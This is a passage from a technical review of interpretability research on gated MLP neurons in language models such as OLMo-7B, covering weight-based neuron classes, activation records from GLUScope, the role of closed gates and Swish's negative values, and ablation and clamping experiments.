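This neuron activates most strongly in the context "puts you on multiple webpages at", which continues with "as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze noticed that many of its strongest activations are on "at" where normal English would have "at once". They suspect that software paraphrased these pages by replacing "once" with a supposed synonym, and that the model also saw versions with "at when". If so, the neuron partly reflects garbled training text, which would be hard to guess from its weights.

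Neuron 29.4180 reads "here" and writes "there", most strongly after "here or". The two words are close in meaning, although the neuron's class suggests that it writes something unrelated to what it reads. Only the gate-output cosine reflects the contrast between the two, and it falls short of the cutoff.

These examples show that each of the five classes contains at least one neuron with a sensible reading, but not how common such neurons are. Gerstner and Schütze concede that one could accuse them of cherry-picking, and that their interpretations may not apply to neurons that respond to several things or to neurons in earlier layers.

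### Countries and products in early layers

In early layers, the input embeddings can give a clearer reading than the unembedding. Gerstner and Schütze looked briefly at about 40 more neurons across OLMo-7B, many of which they had noticed because of strong activations on a particular name. They call most of this analysis "quick and dirty".

Neuron 4.6517 activates on "Ireland". In the unembedding, its gate vector clearly relates to Ireland and other Celtic nations, but its input vector has "Irish" and "Dublin" among many other tokens, and its output vector points away from "UK" and "London". In the input embeddings, "Ireland" is among the top tokens for all three vectors. Neuron 4.5772 activates on "Egypt". In the unembedding, it promotes "ian", as in "Egyptian", while the input embeddings give "Egypt" for all three vectors. Both readings may be right, since a single direction can promote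 the next token and also resemble the current one.

Both are conditional enrichment neurons, the class that Gerstner and Schütze suspect of adding related concepts during factual recall. Neuron 4.10859 fits this idea best, since it reads "Thailand" and writes "Thailand", "Buddha" and "Buddhist". Neuron 4.10882 has "Italy" and "Rome" in its reading vectors but apparently writes only "Italy", so its extra concept is on the reading side. Most of the other country neurons seem to write the same country they read.

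Neuron 0.3338, in the first layer, activates on "iPhone" and belongs to the orthogonal output class. When compared with the input embeddings, all three of its vectors resemble smartphone tokens, the reading vectors most clearly. As with "here" and "there", the class does not show that the neuron's reading and writing vectors relate to the same subject.

### Double checking

In several of these neurons, the two reading vectors have quite different directions but seem to detect the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and explain it with an example in two dimensions:

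w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0, 1), u = (1, 1).

Here u is the direction of some token. The two reading vectors are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with u. If the residual stream points along u, both pre-activations are positive.

In thousands of dimensions, the shared part can be much smaller and still matter. If two reading vectors each have a cosine of 0.3 with a token's direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But in the 4,096 dimensions of OLMo-7B, a cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero, so the token would probably rank near the top for both vectors. Two vectors can therefore have a near-zero cosine and still have related meanings. The same is true of a reading vector and an output vector, as in the smartphone neuron.

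Gerstner and Schütze argue that double checking makes detection more precise. If both reading vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would activate wherever the first coordinate is positive, which is half of the plane. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), large positive activations occur only where both coordinates are positive, a quarter of the plane. But in the other half of the open-gate region, the neuron writes the reverse of its output vector, so the second check determines the sign of the output rather than simply switching the neuron off.

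Neuron 25.8607, a proportional change neuron that activates on "Paris", may use both ends of its output vector. All three of its vectors relate to cities, and the negative end of its output vector relates to national governments and to places that aren't cities, such as villages. When both reading vectors detect a city, the neuron promotes city-related tokens. When only the gate vector detects one, the neuron promotes tokens from the negative end, which would suit a text that uses "Paris" to mean the French government.

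The evidence for double checking is uneven. Among the late-layer neurons in the table, Gerstner and Schütze report it for 28.9766, 29.10900 and 29.4180, but only 29.4180 has nearly perpendicular reading vectors. In the other two, the reading vectors are about 60 degrees apart, so their token lists should overlap somewhat anyway. One could measure how common double checking is by counting how often a neuron's two reading vectors share top tokens and comparing that with the count for mismatched pairs.

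### Several meanings in one vector

A single vector can also encode several concepts, and its top tokens may include only one or two of them. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method for separating these concepts using only the weights. ROTATE relies on the kurtosis of a vector's token scores, which also identifies prediction neurons. Among neurons that earlier work found to encode one clear concept, the median neuron has a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. If directions that encode one concept have high kurtosis, searching for high-kurtosis directions near a mixed vector might recover its separate concepts.

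The search works as follows:

1. Take a weight vector w and a random vector h, and reflect w across the plane perpendicular to h. The result is v = w − 2 (h · w / ‖h‖²) h, which has the same length as w but a different direction.
2. Compute the list z of v's scores for all tokens, and from it the loss −λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w). The first term favors directions that affect a few tokens strongly and the rest hardly at all. The second penalizes directions far from w, and the constant λ sets the balance.
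3. Adjust h by gradient descent until the loss stops falling, or for at most 3,000 steps. The final v is called a vocabulary channel.
4. Mask the tokens with the most extreme scores in this channel, so that they no longer count towards the kurtosis. Then return to the original w with a new random h.

Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 rounds per vector. Masking is essential because without it, nearly every round found the same direction. After 20 rounds, the channels accounted for 19% of the vector's norm without masking and 78% with it. Despite the method's name, each step is a reflection, not a rotation. This doesn't limit the search, since a single reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length.

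Neuron 6528 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it shows how mixed a neuron can be. Its gate vector has channels for "ride" and "platform" and another that points against "school". Its input vector has channels for riding, for animals such as donkeys and horses, and for the word fragment "gl". Its output vector suppresses words for riding and machinery and promotes words such as "mother" and "father".

In neuron 9005 of the same layer, the mixture depends on the sign of the activation. The neuron activates positively on code and formal text with minus signs and comparisons, where it promotes "negative" and "positive". It activates negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", where it promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait".

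Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on the gate vectors of 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For comparison, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each gate vector, they took the 15 SAE features most aligned with it and described them in two ways. The table gives the better of the two SAE scores in each case.

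| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | SAE | Random | Completeness: ROTATE | SAE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

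Faithfulness is the share of channels whose description predicts what activates the neuron. For each description, a language model wrote 40 matching sentences and 40 neutral ones, and a channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more. Completeness is how often a language model picked the right description, out of five, for a passage that had activated the neuron. The right one described the channel most aligned with the stream where the neuron activated, and the other four came from other neurons.

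ROTATE beat the SAE features in every comparison, but more than half of the Gemma channels still failed the faithfulness test. The comparisons somewhat favor ROTATE, because it had 50 channels per vector against 15 SAE features, and the SAEs were trained on activations, not weights. ROTATE finds the channels without any text, but the descriptions used both tokens and passages that activate the neuron.

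The ablations are more direct evidence. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed a channel from a gate vector, the neuron's activation fell to nearly zero on inputs that matched the channel and hardly changed on others. To test output vectors, they inserted each vector into a prompt that makes the model describe the vector's content. Removing a channel cut the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it slightly.

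The plain token list misses most of these channels. In a sample of 20 gate vectors from Gemma, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the original vector's list, and their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000. Tokens unrelated to the vector would also have a median rank near the middle, so the ranks alone can't rule out that the search adds concepts that were never in the vector. However, runs from different random starts found largely the same channels, with an average overlap of 0.8 between their top tokens, and the ablations suggest that the channels matter to the neuron.

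Avrahamy and colleagues also split the plain list into successive groups of 50 tokens and treated each group as a channel. On 20 neurons, faithfulness was 0.10 and completeness 4%, both below chance. So for an ordinary neuron, going further down the token list doesn't reveal its other meanings. The neurons in the OLMo-7B case studies partly avoid this problem because their output vectors have some of the highest kurtosis in the model and are probably among the least mixed.

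Mixed vectors also make cosines harder to interpret. Suppose p and q are perpendicular unit vectors for two concepts, and a neuron has w_in = p + q and w_out = p − q. The input-output cosine is zero, so with a perpendicular gate vector the neuron counts as orthogonal output. But when the gate is open, the neuron adds more p to a stream that contains only p, and removes some q from a stream that contains only q. It enriches one concept and depletes the other, and the two effects cancel in the cosine.

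A high cosine can also be misleading. If w_in is an equal mixture of four perpendicular concepts and w_out is one of them, the cosine is 0.5, which is the cutoff for enrichment. When the gate is open, the neuron promotes that one concept whenever any of the four is present, so only one of the four cases is enrichment.

In both examples, the cosine correctly describes how the neuron changes the stream along w_in as a whole, but w_in need not represent a single concept. Comparing the channels of w_in with those of w_out one by one could show how often this matters. The comparison would still miss anything unrelated to particular tokens, such as the functions of entropy neurons, because ROTATE searches only for directions that favor particular tokens.

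### Large weights that do little

Even a clean direction with a large weight may have little effect on what the model predicts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies this in a one-layer transformer with 256 stream dimensions and 1,024 ReLU neurons. It replaces the neurons with 4,096 features that approximate the MLP layer and are easier to interpret, then computes the strength of every direct connection among tokens, positions, features and output scores, about 331 million in total. Many of these connections go through the same few dimensions, so some are large only as a side effect of others. The paper calls such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the predictions.

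They measured a connection's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the connection changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over text. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the connection, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness.

Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN", because other parts of the model push the score of "utions" down. What little effect it has makes the predictions worse.

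Size is sometimes a good guide to which connections matter. One feature for Chinese text has its largest connections to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these are very helpful. But a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages has its largest connections to tokens in Arabic script. Removing the 70% of connections with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from about 3.4. At every level of pruning, removing the smallest connections raised the loss more than removing the least effective ones.

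These connections are dot products between what one part of the model writes and what another reads, so the result applies directly to token lists. A token near the top of a neuron's output list may be irrelevant if it is never a plausible next token when the neuron is active. The result applies less directly to the input-output cosine, because a neuron never reads its own output and w_in · w_out isn't a connection the model uses. But a similar caution holds, because a cosine of 0.6 shows that the neuron writes along its input vector without showing that this changes any prediction.

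It is unclear how common such idle weights are in larger gated models. Random directions have cosines four times as large in 256 dimensions as in OLMo-7B's 4,096, but a larger model may also store many more concepts. Actual text is a useful check on a token list. Neuron 28.4737 is most active just before the word "Reviews", which supports the interpretation based on its tokens. The strongest example for neuron 29.10900 shows only that "these" would have been plausible.

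## What recorded activations show

A neuron's weights don't show which inputs it receives, but records of its activations on text do. Researchers can use these records to test two expectations based on the weights. Token readings suggest the contexts in which a neuron should activate, and the cosine between its reading vectors suggests how often its two pre-activations should share a sign.

For some of the extra neurons they examined in OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze informally compared the tokens read from the weights with the contexts that activate the neuron. Neuron 30.8535 has forms of "one" in all three vectors and activates on "Xbox", where "One" is a likely next word. Neuron 30.5372 promotes "natural" and suppresses tokens such as "institute". It activates on "Massachusetts", where a negative activation would help predict "Institute of Technology".

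The weights of other neurons match the text that activates them less closely. All three vectors of neuron 31.10424 relate to "score", but it activates on "Paris". The vectors of neuron 30.3143 relate to words about officials and uncertainty, but it activates on "Philippines". Gerstner and Schütze could not explain either case. They didn't pick these neurons systematically, so we can't tell from the examples how often a neuron's weights match the text that activates it.

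### Separating the four sign combinations

A SwiGLU neuron's activation is positive when its gate and up pre-activations are both positive or both negative, so a list of its strongest positive activations can mix the two cases. A negative activation can also arise in two ways, because either pre-activation can be the negative one. Older tools such as Neuroscope, a website of top-activating texts, don't separate these cases because they were designed for ungated neurons.

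GLUScope does separate them. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B-0424, the same release as in their taxonomy paper, on a random sample of its training data, Dolma. The sample has 45,734 texts of at most 1,024 tokens each, a little over 20 million tokens in total. With 352,256 neurons, this gives about seven trillion activations, far too many to store, so they kept a summary for each neuron and each sign combination:

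- the number of tokens on which the combination occurred
- the averages of the gate pre-activation, its Swish value, the input pre-activation and the activation
- the 16 most extreme values of each of these quantities, with the texts in which they occurred

Each text can appear only once per list, so one repetitive document can't fill a list. The run took about five days on one A100 GPU, compared with 25 hours for the earlier run that stored only the strongest positive and negative examples. Creating a page for another neuron now takes less than a minute because the model doesn't need to process the whole sample again.

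The lists cover only the extremes of each combination, so they show little about a neuron's typical activations. GLUScope provides only averages and counts for those.

### Neuron 31.9634 and the word "again"

The depletion neuron 31.9634, in OLMo-7B's last layer, illustrates why the four combinations matter. The 2025 and 2026 papers record it with opposite signs for w_in and w_out. With the 2026 signs, which apply from here on, its cosines are:

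cos(w_gate, w_in) = 0.7164, cos(w_gate, w_out) = −0.7218, cos(w_in, w_out) = −0.8542.

The output vector points towards "again" and a few similar tokens. Both reading vectors point away from it, towards "minus again". Since the reading vectors are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the two pre-activations to share a sign most of the time. If the stream pointed in all directions equally often, a cosine of 0.7164 would make the signs agree on 75% of tokens. The records show something quite different:

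| Gate pre-activation | Input pre-activation | Share of cases | Activation | Effect on "again" | Contexts of the strongest activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | under 15% | up to 3.48 | promotes | no clear pattern |
| positive | negative | 67.7% | down to −5.12 | suppresses | before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later" |
| negative | positive | under 15% | negative | suppresses | no clear pattern |
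| negative | negative | 17.34% | up to 1.58 | promotes | where "again" is the next word or a plausible one |

The two combinations with a positive input pre-activation together make up about 15% of cases. The signs therefore agree in at most 32% of cases, less than half the rate expected from the cosine alone.

A large average component in the stream could explain this. If the reading vectors have equal lengths, the direction w_gate − w_in has a cosine of 0.38 with w_gate and −0.38 with w_in. A constant component along this direction would push the gate pre-activation up and the input pre-activation down on every token. The two could then usually have opposite signs while still rising and falling together from token to token, as the cosine between w_gate and w_in suggests. Gerstner and Schütze didn't test this explanation.

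The most common combination is hard to describe with the neuron's class. The open gate indicates "minus again", while the negative input pre-activation indicates "again", so the stream seems to contain evidence both for and against the word. The neuron then writes "minus again", which strengthens what the gate vector detects and weakens what the input vector detects. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron may be ensuring that the model predicts "meanwhile" or "instead" rather than the fairly similar "again".

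A short calculation shows how weak the depletion is here. Write g and u for the gate and input pre-activations. When the gate is wide open, Swish(g) is close to g, so the activation is approximately

g · u = ¼ (g + u)² − ¼ (g − u)².

The activation is largest in magnitude when the residual stream points along w_gate + w_in for positive u, and along w_gate − w_in for negative u. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) use these two combinations as a neuron's effective reading directions and treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign of the activation.

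For neuron 31.9634, with reading vectors of equal length, this gives a cosine between what the neuron detects and what it writes of −0.85 when u is positive and −0.18 when u is negative. "Depletion" therefore describes the neuron well in a combination that occurs in under 15% of cases, but poorly in the one that occurs in two thirds of them.

Even where the label fits best, the contexts are hard to interpret. The strongest activation with both pre-activations positive is on "door", before "often", and the next is on the end of "volcanoes", before "body". In both cases the neuron promotes "again" by removing "minus again", although neither text has an obvious connection with the word. Gerstner and Schütze hypothesize that interference from superposition sometimes makes the residual stream point towards "minus again" by accident, and that the neuron removes this interference.

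### A readable pattern behind a closed gate

The contexts are clearest when both pre-activations are negative. This often happens on "once", for example, where "once again" would be a natural phrase. According to Gerstner and Schütze, "again" already ranks high among the model's predictions there, though another word may still rank higher. The neuron makes "again" even more likely.

Having some "again" in the stream makes both pre-activations negative. If the gate pre-activation is only slightly negative, Swish returns a negative number clearly different from zero. Multiplying this number by the negative input pre-activation gives a positive activation, so the neuron adds more "again" to the stream. It therefore enriches in this case, although it is a depletion neuron by its weights.

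Ignoring Swish's negative values would remove this effect completely, because a ReLU gate would return zero. Swish never goes below about −0.28, so an activation of 1.58 requires an input pre-activation of −5.7 or lower. The effect isn't tiny, because the input can be large even when the gate multiplies it by a small negative number.

The push also weakens when both pre-activations are strongly negative. If both equal t, the activation is t · Swish(t), which for negative t peaks at about 0.48 near t = −2.2 and falls to 0.17 at t = −5. A neuron with this geometry therefore boosts "again" most when the word is moderately present and barely changes it when the word is strongly present. This would suit contexts where "again" is a serious candidate but not yet certain.

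A conventional list of top activations would have missed these contexts because the largest positive activations occur when the gate is open. Those reach 3.48, more than twice the maximum when the gate is closed, so examples such as "door" and "volcanoes" would have filled the list. A researcher who looked only at that list might have concluded that the neuron has no interpretable role in promoting "again".

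Gerstner and Schütze believe they were the first to show that negative values of Swish can play a crucial role in how transformers work. The records for this neuron show only that a closed gate can produce a readable pattern that differs from the open-gate patterns and runs against the neuron's class. They don't show that the model's predictions depend on this pattern, since a push of at most 1.58 on an already likely word could matter a lot or hardly at all. Finding out would require changing the neuron and measuring the effect.

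### Enrichment neurons have the most closed gates

The mismatch between weights and behavior extends beyond one neuron. Using the GLUScope data, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between a neuron's input-output cosine and how often its gate pre-activation is positive. The *GLUScope* paper doesn't give a coefficient, and its code example covers only layer 15. Neither the cosine nor the frequency changes when w_in and w_out both flip signs, so the arbitrary sign convention can't affect the result.

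The neurons whose weights look most like enrichment have gates that are open least often. Since a closed gate reverses a neuron's effect, a conditional enrichment neuron can deplete on most tokens. The gates of depletion neurons tend to be open more often, so their label is accurate on a larger share of tokens. Neuron 31.9634, for example, has an input-output cosine of −0.85 and a gate that is open in 68% to 83% of cases.

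OLMo's neurons have no biases, so these frequencies must come from the stream. If every normalized stream vector x were as likely as its negative −x, each gate would be open on half of all tokens. When a gate is closed on most tokens, its gate vector points against something the stream usually contains. The correlation thus links the angle between a neuron's input and output vectors to the direction of its gate vector relative to the stream vectors of typical text, which the three cosines don't measure.

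Gurnee and colleagues found a similar relation in GPT-2 and Pythia, though layer depth could partly explain it. Depth can't explain a correlation within a single layer, such as OLMo's layer 15. However, if that layer contains OLMo's separate cluster of conditional depletion neurons, the correlation may largely reflect a difference between two groups of neurons, and it could be weaker in other model families.

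How often a gate is open also doesn't determine which sign dominates the neuron's total output. Suppose a conditional enrichment neuron has an input pre-activation of constant size and a normally distributed gate pre-activation that is positive on 16% of tokens. If the gate pre-activation has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the reversed output totals about three times the output with the expected sign. With a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 3, the gate is open just as often, but the output with the expected sign is more than twice as large in total. This is because more gate pre-activations are far from zero in the second case, and the neuron's output is close to zero when they are strongly negative but large when they are strongly positive.

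GLUScope stores the count and average activation for each sign combination. Multiplying each count by the size of the average activation would show how much of a neuron's output has the sign its class suggests, which would be more informative than only knowing how often the gate is open. Anyone could do this calculation for every neuron in OLMo-7B.

### What closed gates add up to

Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the combined effect of closed gates in ten gated models. They moved the stream slightly in a random direction before an MLP layer and recorded how the layer's output changed along that direction. The layer damps the movement if its output changes in the opposite direction. They then used the layer's derivative to divide the average damping exactly among neurons grouped by whether the gate was open and whether the neuron's output vector pointed with or against its input vector.

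In all ten models, neurons with positive alignment and closed gates accounted for at least 59% of the average damping in the early-middle layers. In seven models, closed gates accounted for nearly all of it. Neurons with open gates had little net effect there because those with positive alignment amplified what they read while those with negative alignment reduced it.

Of the ten models, OLMo-1B gets the smallest share of its damping from closed gates, though that share is still 66%. Most of the rest comes from open neurons with negative alignment, which fits the large group of conditional depletion neurons in its middle layers.

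On average, a gated layer reduced a direction in the stream by 15% to 46%, depending on the model. Many of the neurons responsible would count as enrichment neurons from their weights alone. However, Dam and Gopalakrishnan used only the sign of the alignment, so their groups also include weakly aligned neurons that the taxonomy puts in the orthogonal output class. Although the average effect was a reduction, the layers amplified between a fifth and a third of individual directions.

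These measurements describe how a layer responds to a small change in its input, not how much each neuron writes. A random direction also may not represent any concept. Closed gates could therefore account for most of the average damping while open gates perform most of the computation that depends on the meaning of the text.

Results from Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest this. They compared MLP neurons with transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using more interpretable features. For the neurons, they kept only the roughly 50 largest activations per layer at each token and set the others to zero. Closed gates rarely produce activations this large. In Gemma 3 4B, which uses GELU, a closed gate multiplies the input pre-activation by at most 0.17 in absolute value.

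Dropping the smaller activations made the error in reconstructing the layer's output larger than the output's own variance, and it changed the model's predictions considerably. After Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a single linear map to correct the reduced output, the predictions were closer to those of the original model than with transcoders, though the reconstruction error remained well above that of the transcoders.

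The many small activations make up a substantial part of the layer's output, but adding the same correction for every token can compensate for much of the effect that discarding them has on predictions. This supports interpreting a neuron mainly by what it does when its gate is open, as the taxonomy does. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of closed gates, because the discarded activations also include many small ones from open gates.

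Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how easily an evaluator could tell neurons apart by the texts that activate them. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used examples from the whole range. Top examples, including those in GLUScope's lists, can therefore make a neuron look more specialized than it usually is.

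Even if the average effect is small, the closed gate could be essential for some neurons. Kong et al. (2026) argue in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* that language models use negative pre-activations in a small group of neurons to process syntax. Their evidence comes from interventions, which can test whether predictions depend on these values.

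## What happens when classified neurons are changed

To find out whether a model's predictions depend on a neuron, researchers change the neuron and measure what happens to the predictions. The most common change is ablation, which sets the neuron's activation to zero or to its average.

Ablating a class of neurons can damage a model for reasons other than the cosines that define the class. Neurons with longer output vectors write more, and neurons that are active on more tokens can affect more predictions. Depth matters too, because later layers can respond to an early neuron's output, while a neuron in the last layer affects the token scores directly. In OLMo-7B, depletion neurons are mostly in the last layers, and neurons with lower input-output cosines tend to have their gates open more often. A fair test would therefore compare a class with the same number of other neurons from the same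 layers, with similar output vector lengths and activation frequencies.

A few extreme neurons can also dominate the result. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking just three neurons makes a model with 72 billion parameters collapse. (The paper counts over 1.1 billion neurons in that model, so it must use the word more broadly. A SwiGLU neuron there would have three vectors of 8,192 numbers, so 72 billion parameters would be enough for only about three million of them.) The critical neurons cluster in the outer layers, particularly in the down projections. A class that contained one of them would seem essential even if its other members did nothing, and a random control set of the same size would probably not contain one. Repeating the ablation without the most influential members of the class would show whether they caused the effect.

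### Strengthening and weakening neurons

*Weakening neurons* (2026), by Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze, is the study closest to the taxonomy. It sorts gated neurons into strengthening neurons, which write along their input vector, and weakening neurons, which write against it. According to Oh and colleagues, the method uses the input-output cosine, compares it with that of mismatched pairs, and ignores the arbitrary sign of the gate. Enrichment and conditional enrichment neurons should therefore count as strengthening, and both kinds of depletion neuron as weakening.

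The new groups can't simply merge the old classes, though. In OLMo-7B, 61% of neurons have an input-output cosine between −0.5 and 0.5, and many of these cosines are much further from zero than chance would produce. For example, the proportional change neuron 30.10972 has a cosine of −0.42, which is 27 standard deviations from zero for random directions, so it would probably count as weakening. The orthogonal output neuron 29.4180 has a cosine of only 0.07, so its label would depend on how widely the cosines of mismatched pairs vary in its layer.

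Dam and Gopalakrishnan adopted the two terms but kept their own rule, which gives every neuron one of the two labels based only on the sign of the alignment. A result about weakening neurons under either rule may not hold for the 3.8% of OLMo-7B's neurons that the 2025 cutoff classifies as depletion or conditional depletion.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan also summarize the main finding of *Weakening neurons*, which is that weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. They do this in one sentence and don't describe the models, the ablation method, the controls or the size of the effect. Their summary alone isn't enough to tell whether the effect comes from the alignment or from something else these neurons share.

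The finding is plausible because a closed gate reverses a neuron's effect, so a weakening neuron strengthens what it reads when its gate is closed. Neuron 31.9634 makes "again" more likely after "once" in this way.

Activation frequency probably can't explain the effect. In OLMo-7B, the gates of weakening neurons are open more often than most. If this is also true in other models, their gates are closed on fewer tokens than those of random control neurons. Depth is a more plausible explanation, because the median input-output cosine is negative in the last layers of all twelve models in the 2025 census. The control neurons therefore need to come from the same layers as the weakening neurons.

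The finding may seem to conflict with Dam and Gopalakrishnan's own measurements. In each of ten gated models, they removed the previous layer's output from an MLP layer's input and measured how the MLP layer's output changed along that direction. Closed-gate strengthening neurons accounted for 71% to 140% of the resulting damping. (The share can exceed 100% because open-gate strengthening neurons have the opposite effect.) Closed-gate weakening neurons contributed almost nothing, at most 0.013 times the size of the previous layer's output.

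But damping is different from influence on predictions. A small group of neurons can have little effect on the layer's average response and still determine which of two likely words the model predicts. Neuron 31.9634 might do this with "again" and "instead".

### Clamping the gates of a few neurons

Kong et al. tested closed gates directly, but they chose their neurons by a criterion unrelated to the cosines. They ran each model on Wikipedia text and collected every neuron's gate pre-activations. They rescaled each neuron's values to mean zero and variance one, then calculated their Wasserstein distance from a standard normal distribution, which measures how far the values would have to move to match that distribution. Neurons with the largest distances are called Wasserstein neurons, and they tend to produce very different pre-activations for similar inputs.

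The intervention replaced the gate pre-activation z of selected neurons with max(z, 0), which sets negative values to zero. Since Swish(0) is zero, the neuron outputs nothing when its gate is closed and behaves normally when the gate is open. In Llama 3.1 8B, selecting 1% of neurons means selecting about 143 in each of the 32 layers.

Clamping 2% of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and clamping 5% doubled that of Qwen3 8B. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so doubling it adds about 0.69 nats to the loss. Clamping the same number of random neurons in each layer had a much smaller effect.

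Kong et al. also wanted to know which abilities the clamped models lost. A model with a higher loss will probably do worse at most tasks, so they built a second control with the same perplexity. For this control, they clamped the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances, adding more until the perplexity matched that of the model with 1% of its Wasserstein neurons clamped. This took 20% to 50% of the neurons in every layer, depending on the model.

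They tested grammar with BLiMP and TSE, two collections of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is nearly identical but ungrammatical. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They compared the results with eight benchmarks on science, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were as follows:

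| Neurons clamped | Share of each layer | Grammar | Average rise in error on the other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Wasserstein distance | 1% | large drop | about 4 percentage points |
| Random | 1% | little change | almost none |
| Smallest Wasserstein distance | 40% | little change | about 11 percentage points |

Among the other benchmarks, clamping the Wasserstein neurons did more damage than the matched control only on TruthfulQA (5 points against 2). Clamping also impaired grammar in Mistral and Qwen, though less in Qwen. In Llama, the extra loss relative to the matched control was mostly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, with little on nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

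A neuron in Pythia 1.4B, which has no gates, suggests how negative values could carry grammatical information. Kong et al. looked for pairs of similar input vectors that give this neuron very different pre-activations. Most of the top ten pairs involved function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much more negative than the other.

The same could happen in a gated neuron. Suppose its gate pre-activation is −1 on one token and −5 on another, and its input pre-activation is 3 on both. The activations are about −0.81 and −0.10. After clamping, both are zero, so later layers receive the same output from this neuron for both tokens.

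### Is this an effect of class?

Depth can't explain why Wasserstein neurons matter more than random ones, because Kong et al. took the same share from every layer in both conditions. They also rescaled the pre-activations, so the length of the gate vector didn't affect the selection. But rescaling also removes the average, so the Wasserstein distance doesn't measure how often a gate is closed. Two neurons can have the same distance even if one is closed on 20% of tokens and the other on 80%. The selected neurons could also have unusually long input or output vectors, which would make their closed-gate output larger.

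Larger or more frequent outputs could explain why clamping so few neurons raised the perplexity so much, but they explain the loss of grammar less well. Clamping enough other neurons to reach the same perplexity mostly harmed different abilities. It should have harmed the same ones if Wasserstein neurons were just stronger versions of the others.

The weight classes may not be responsible either. The selection of Wasserstein neurons doesn't use w_in or w_out, so they could come from any of the six classes. Kong et al. also divided Llama 3.1 8B into eight groups of four layers and clamped the neurons in one group at a time, and the early groups had the largest effect. Clamping only the first four layers raised the error by 20% on sentences that test where words such as "any" and "ever" can appear. Conditional enrichment neurons, the most common input manipulators, are concentrated later. In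 Llama-3.2-3B they are most common in layers 7 to 11 of 28, roughly equivalent to layers 8 to 12 in a 32-layer model. The comparison isn't conclusive, because damage to early layers can spread through the rest of the network. When Kong et al. clamped progressively more groups, starting from the first layer, the errors kept accumulating.

To connect the two lines of work, one could compute the input-output cosine of each Wasserstein neuron, then clamp the strengthening and weakening neurons separately. If clamping the weakening neurons caused most of the loss of grammar, that would link the result to the finding in *Weakening neurons*. If clamping each group caused similar damage in proportion to its output, the shape of the gate's distribution would be a better guide to function than the cosine.

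### Removing the output of all closed gates

Dam and Gopalakrishnan extended the intervention to every neuron. Removing the output of all closed gates brought the average damping in the early-middle layers close to zero in all ten gated models, but it also destroyed the models' ability to predict text. The loss rose to between 3.9 and 13.3 nats, and the upper end of that range is worse than a model would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Removing a similar amount of output from open gates also destroyed the models' ability to predict text but left the damping in place.

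A broken model is a poor basis for conclusions about normal computation, so a milder intervention set only the half of the gate values closest to zero to exactly zero. Depending on the model, 59% to 85% of these values came from closed gates. The damping fell to 74% to 89% of its original level, and the loss rose by only 0.06 to 0.35 nats. A control experiment switched off randomly chosen open gates until the loss rose by the same amount. This took 3.7% to 13.1% of the open gates and left the damping within 2% of its original value, so the drop in damping wasn't a side effect of worse predictions.

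These experiments change all neurons whose gate values meet the criterion, regardless of the direction they write in. The link to strengthening neurons comes from the separate calculation that divides the damping among groups. Clamping the strengthening and weakening neurons separately would test that link directly.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan also continued to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on 249 million tokens while gradually reducing the negative part of Swish to zero, which gave the model time to adapt. They trained a control copy on the same text with Swish unchanged. Their main outcome was the cosine between the outputs of adjacent layers, which is negative when one layer partly cancels another. It rose from −0.184 to 0.021 in the altered model but remained negative, at −0.170, in the control. The average damping almost disappeared in the altered model (0.020 against 0.291 in the control), and neurons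 with open gates did not take over the damping.

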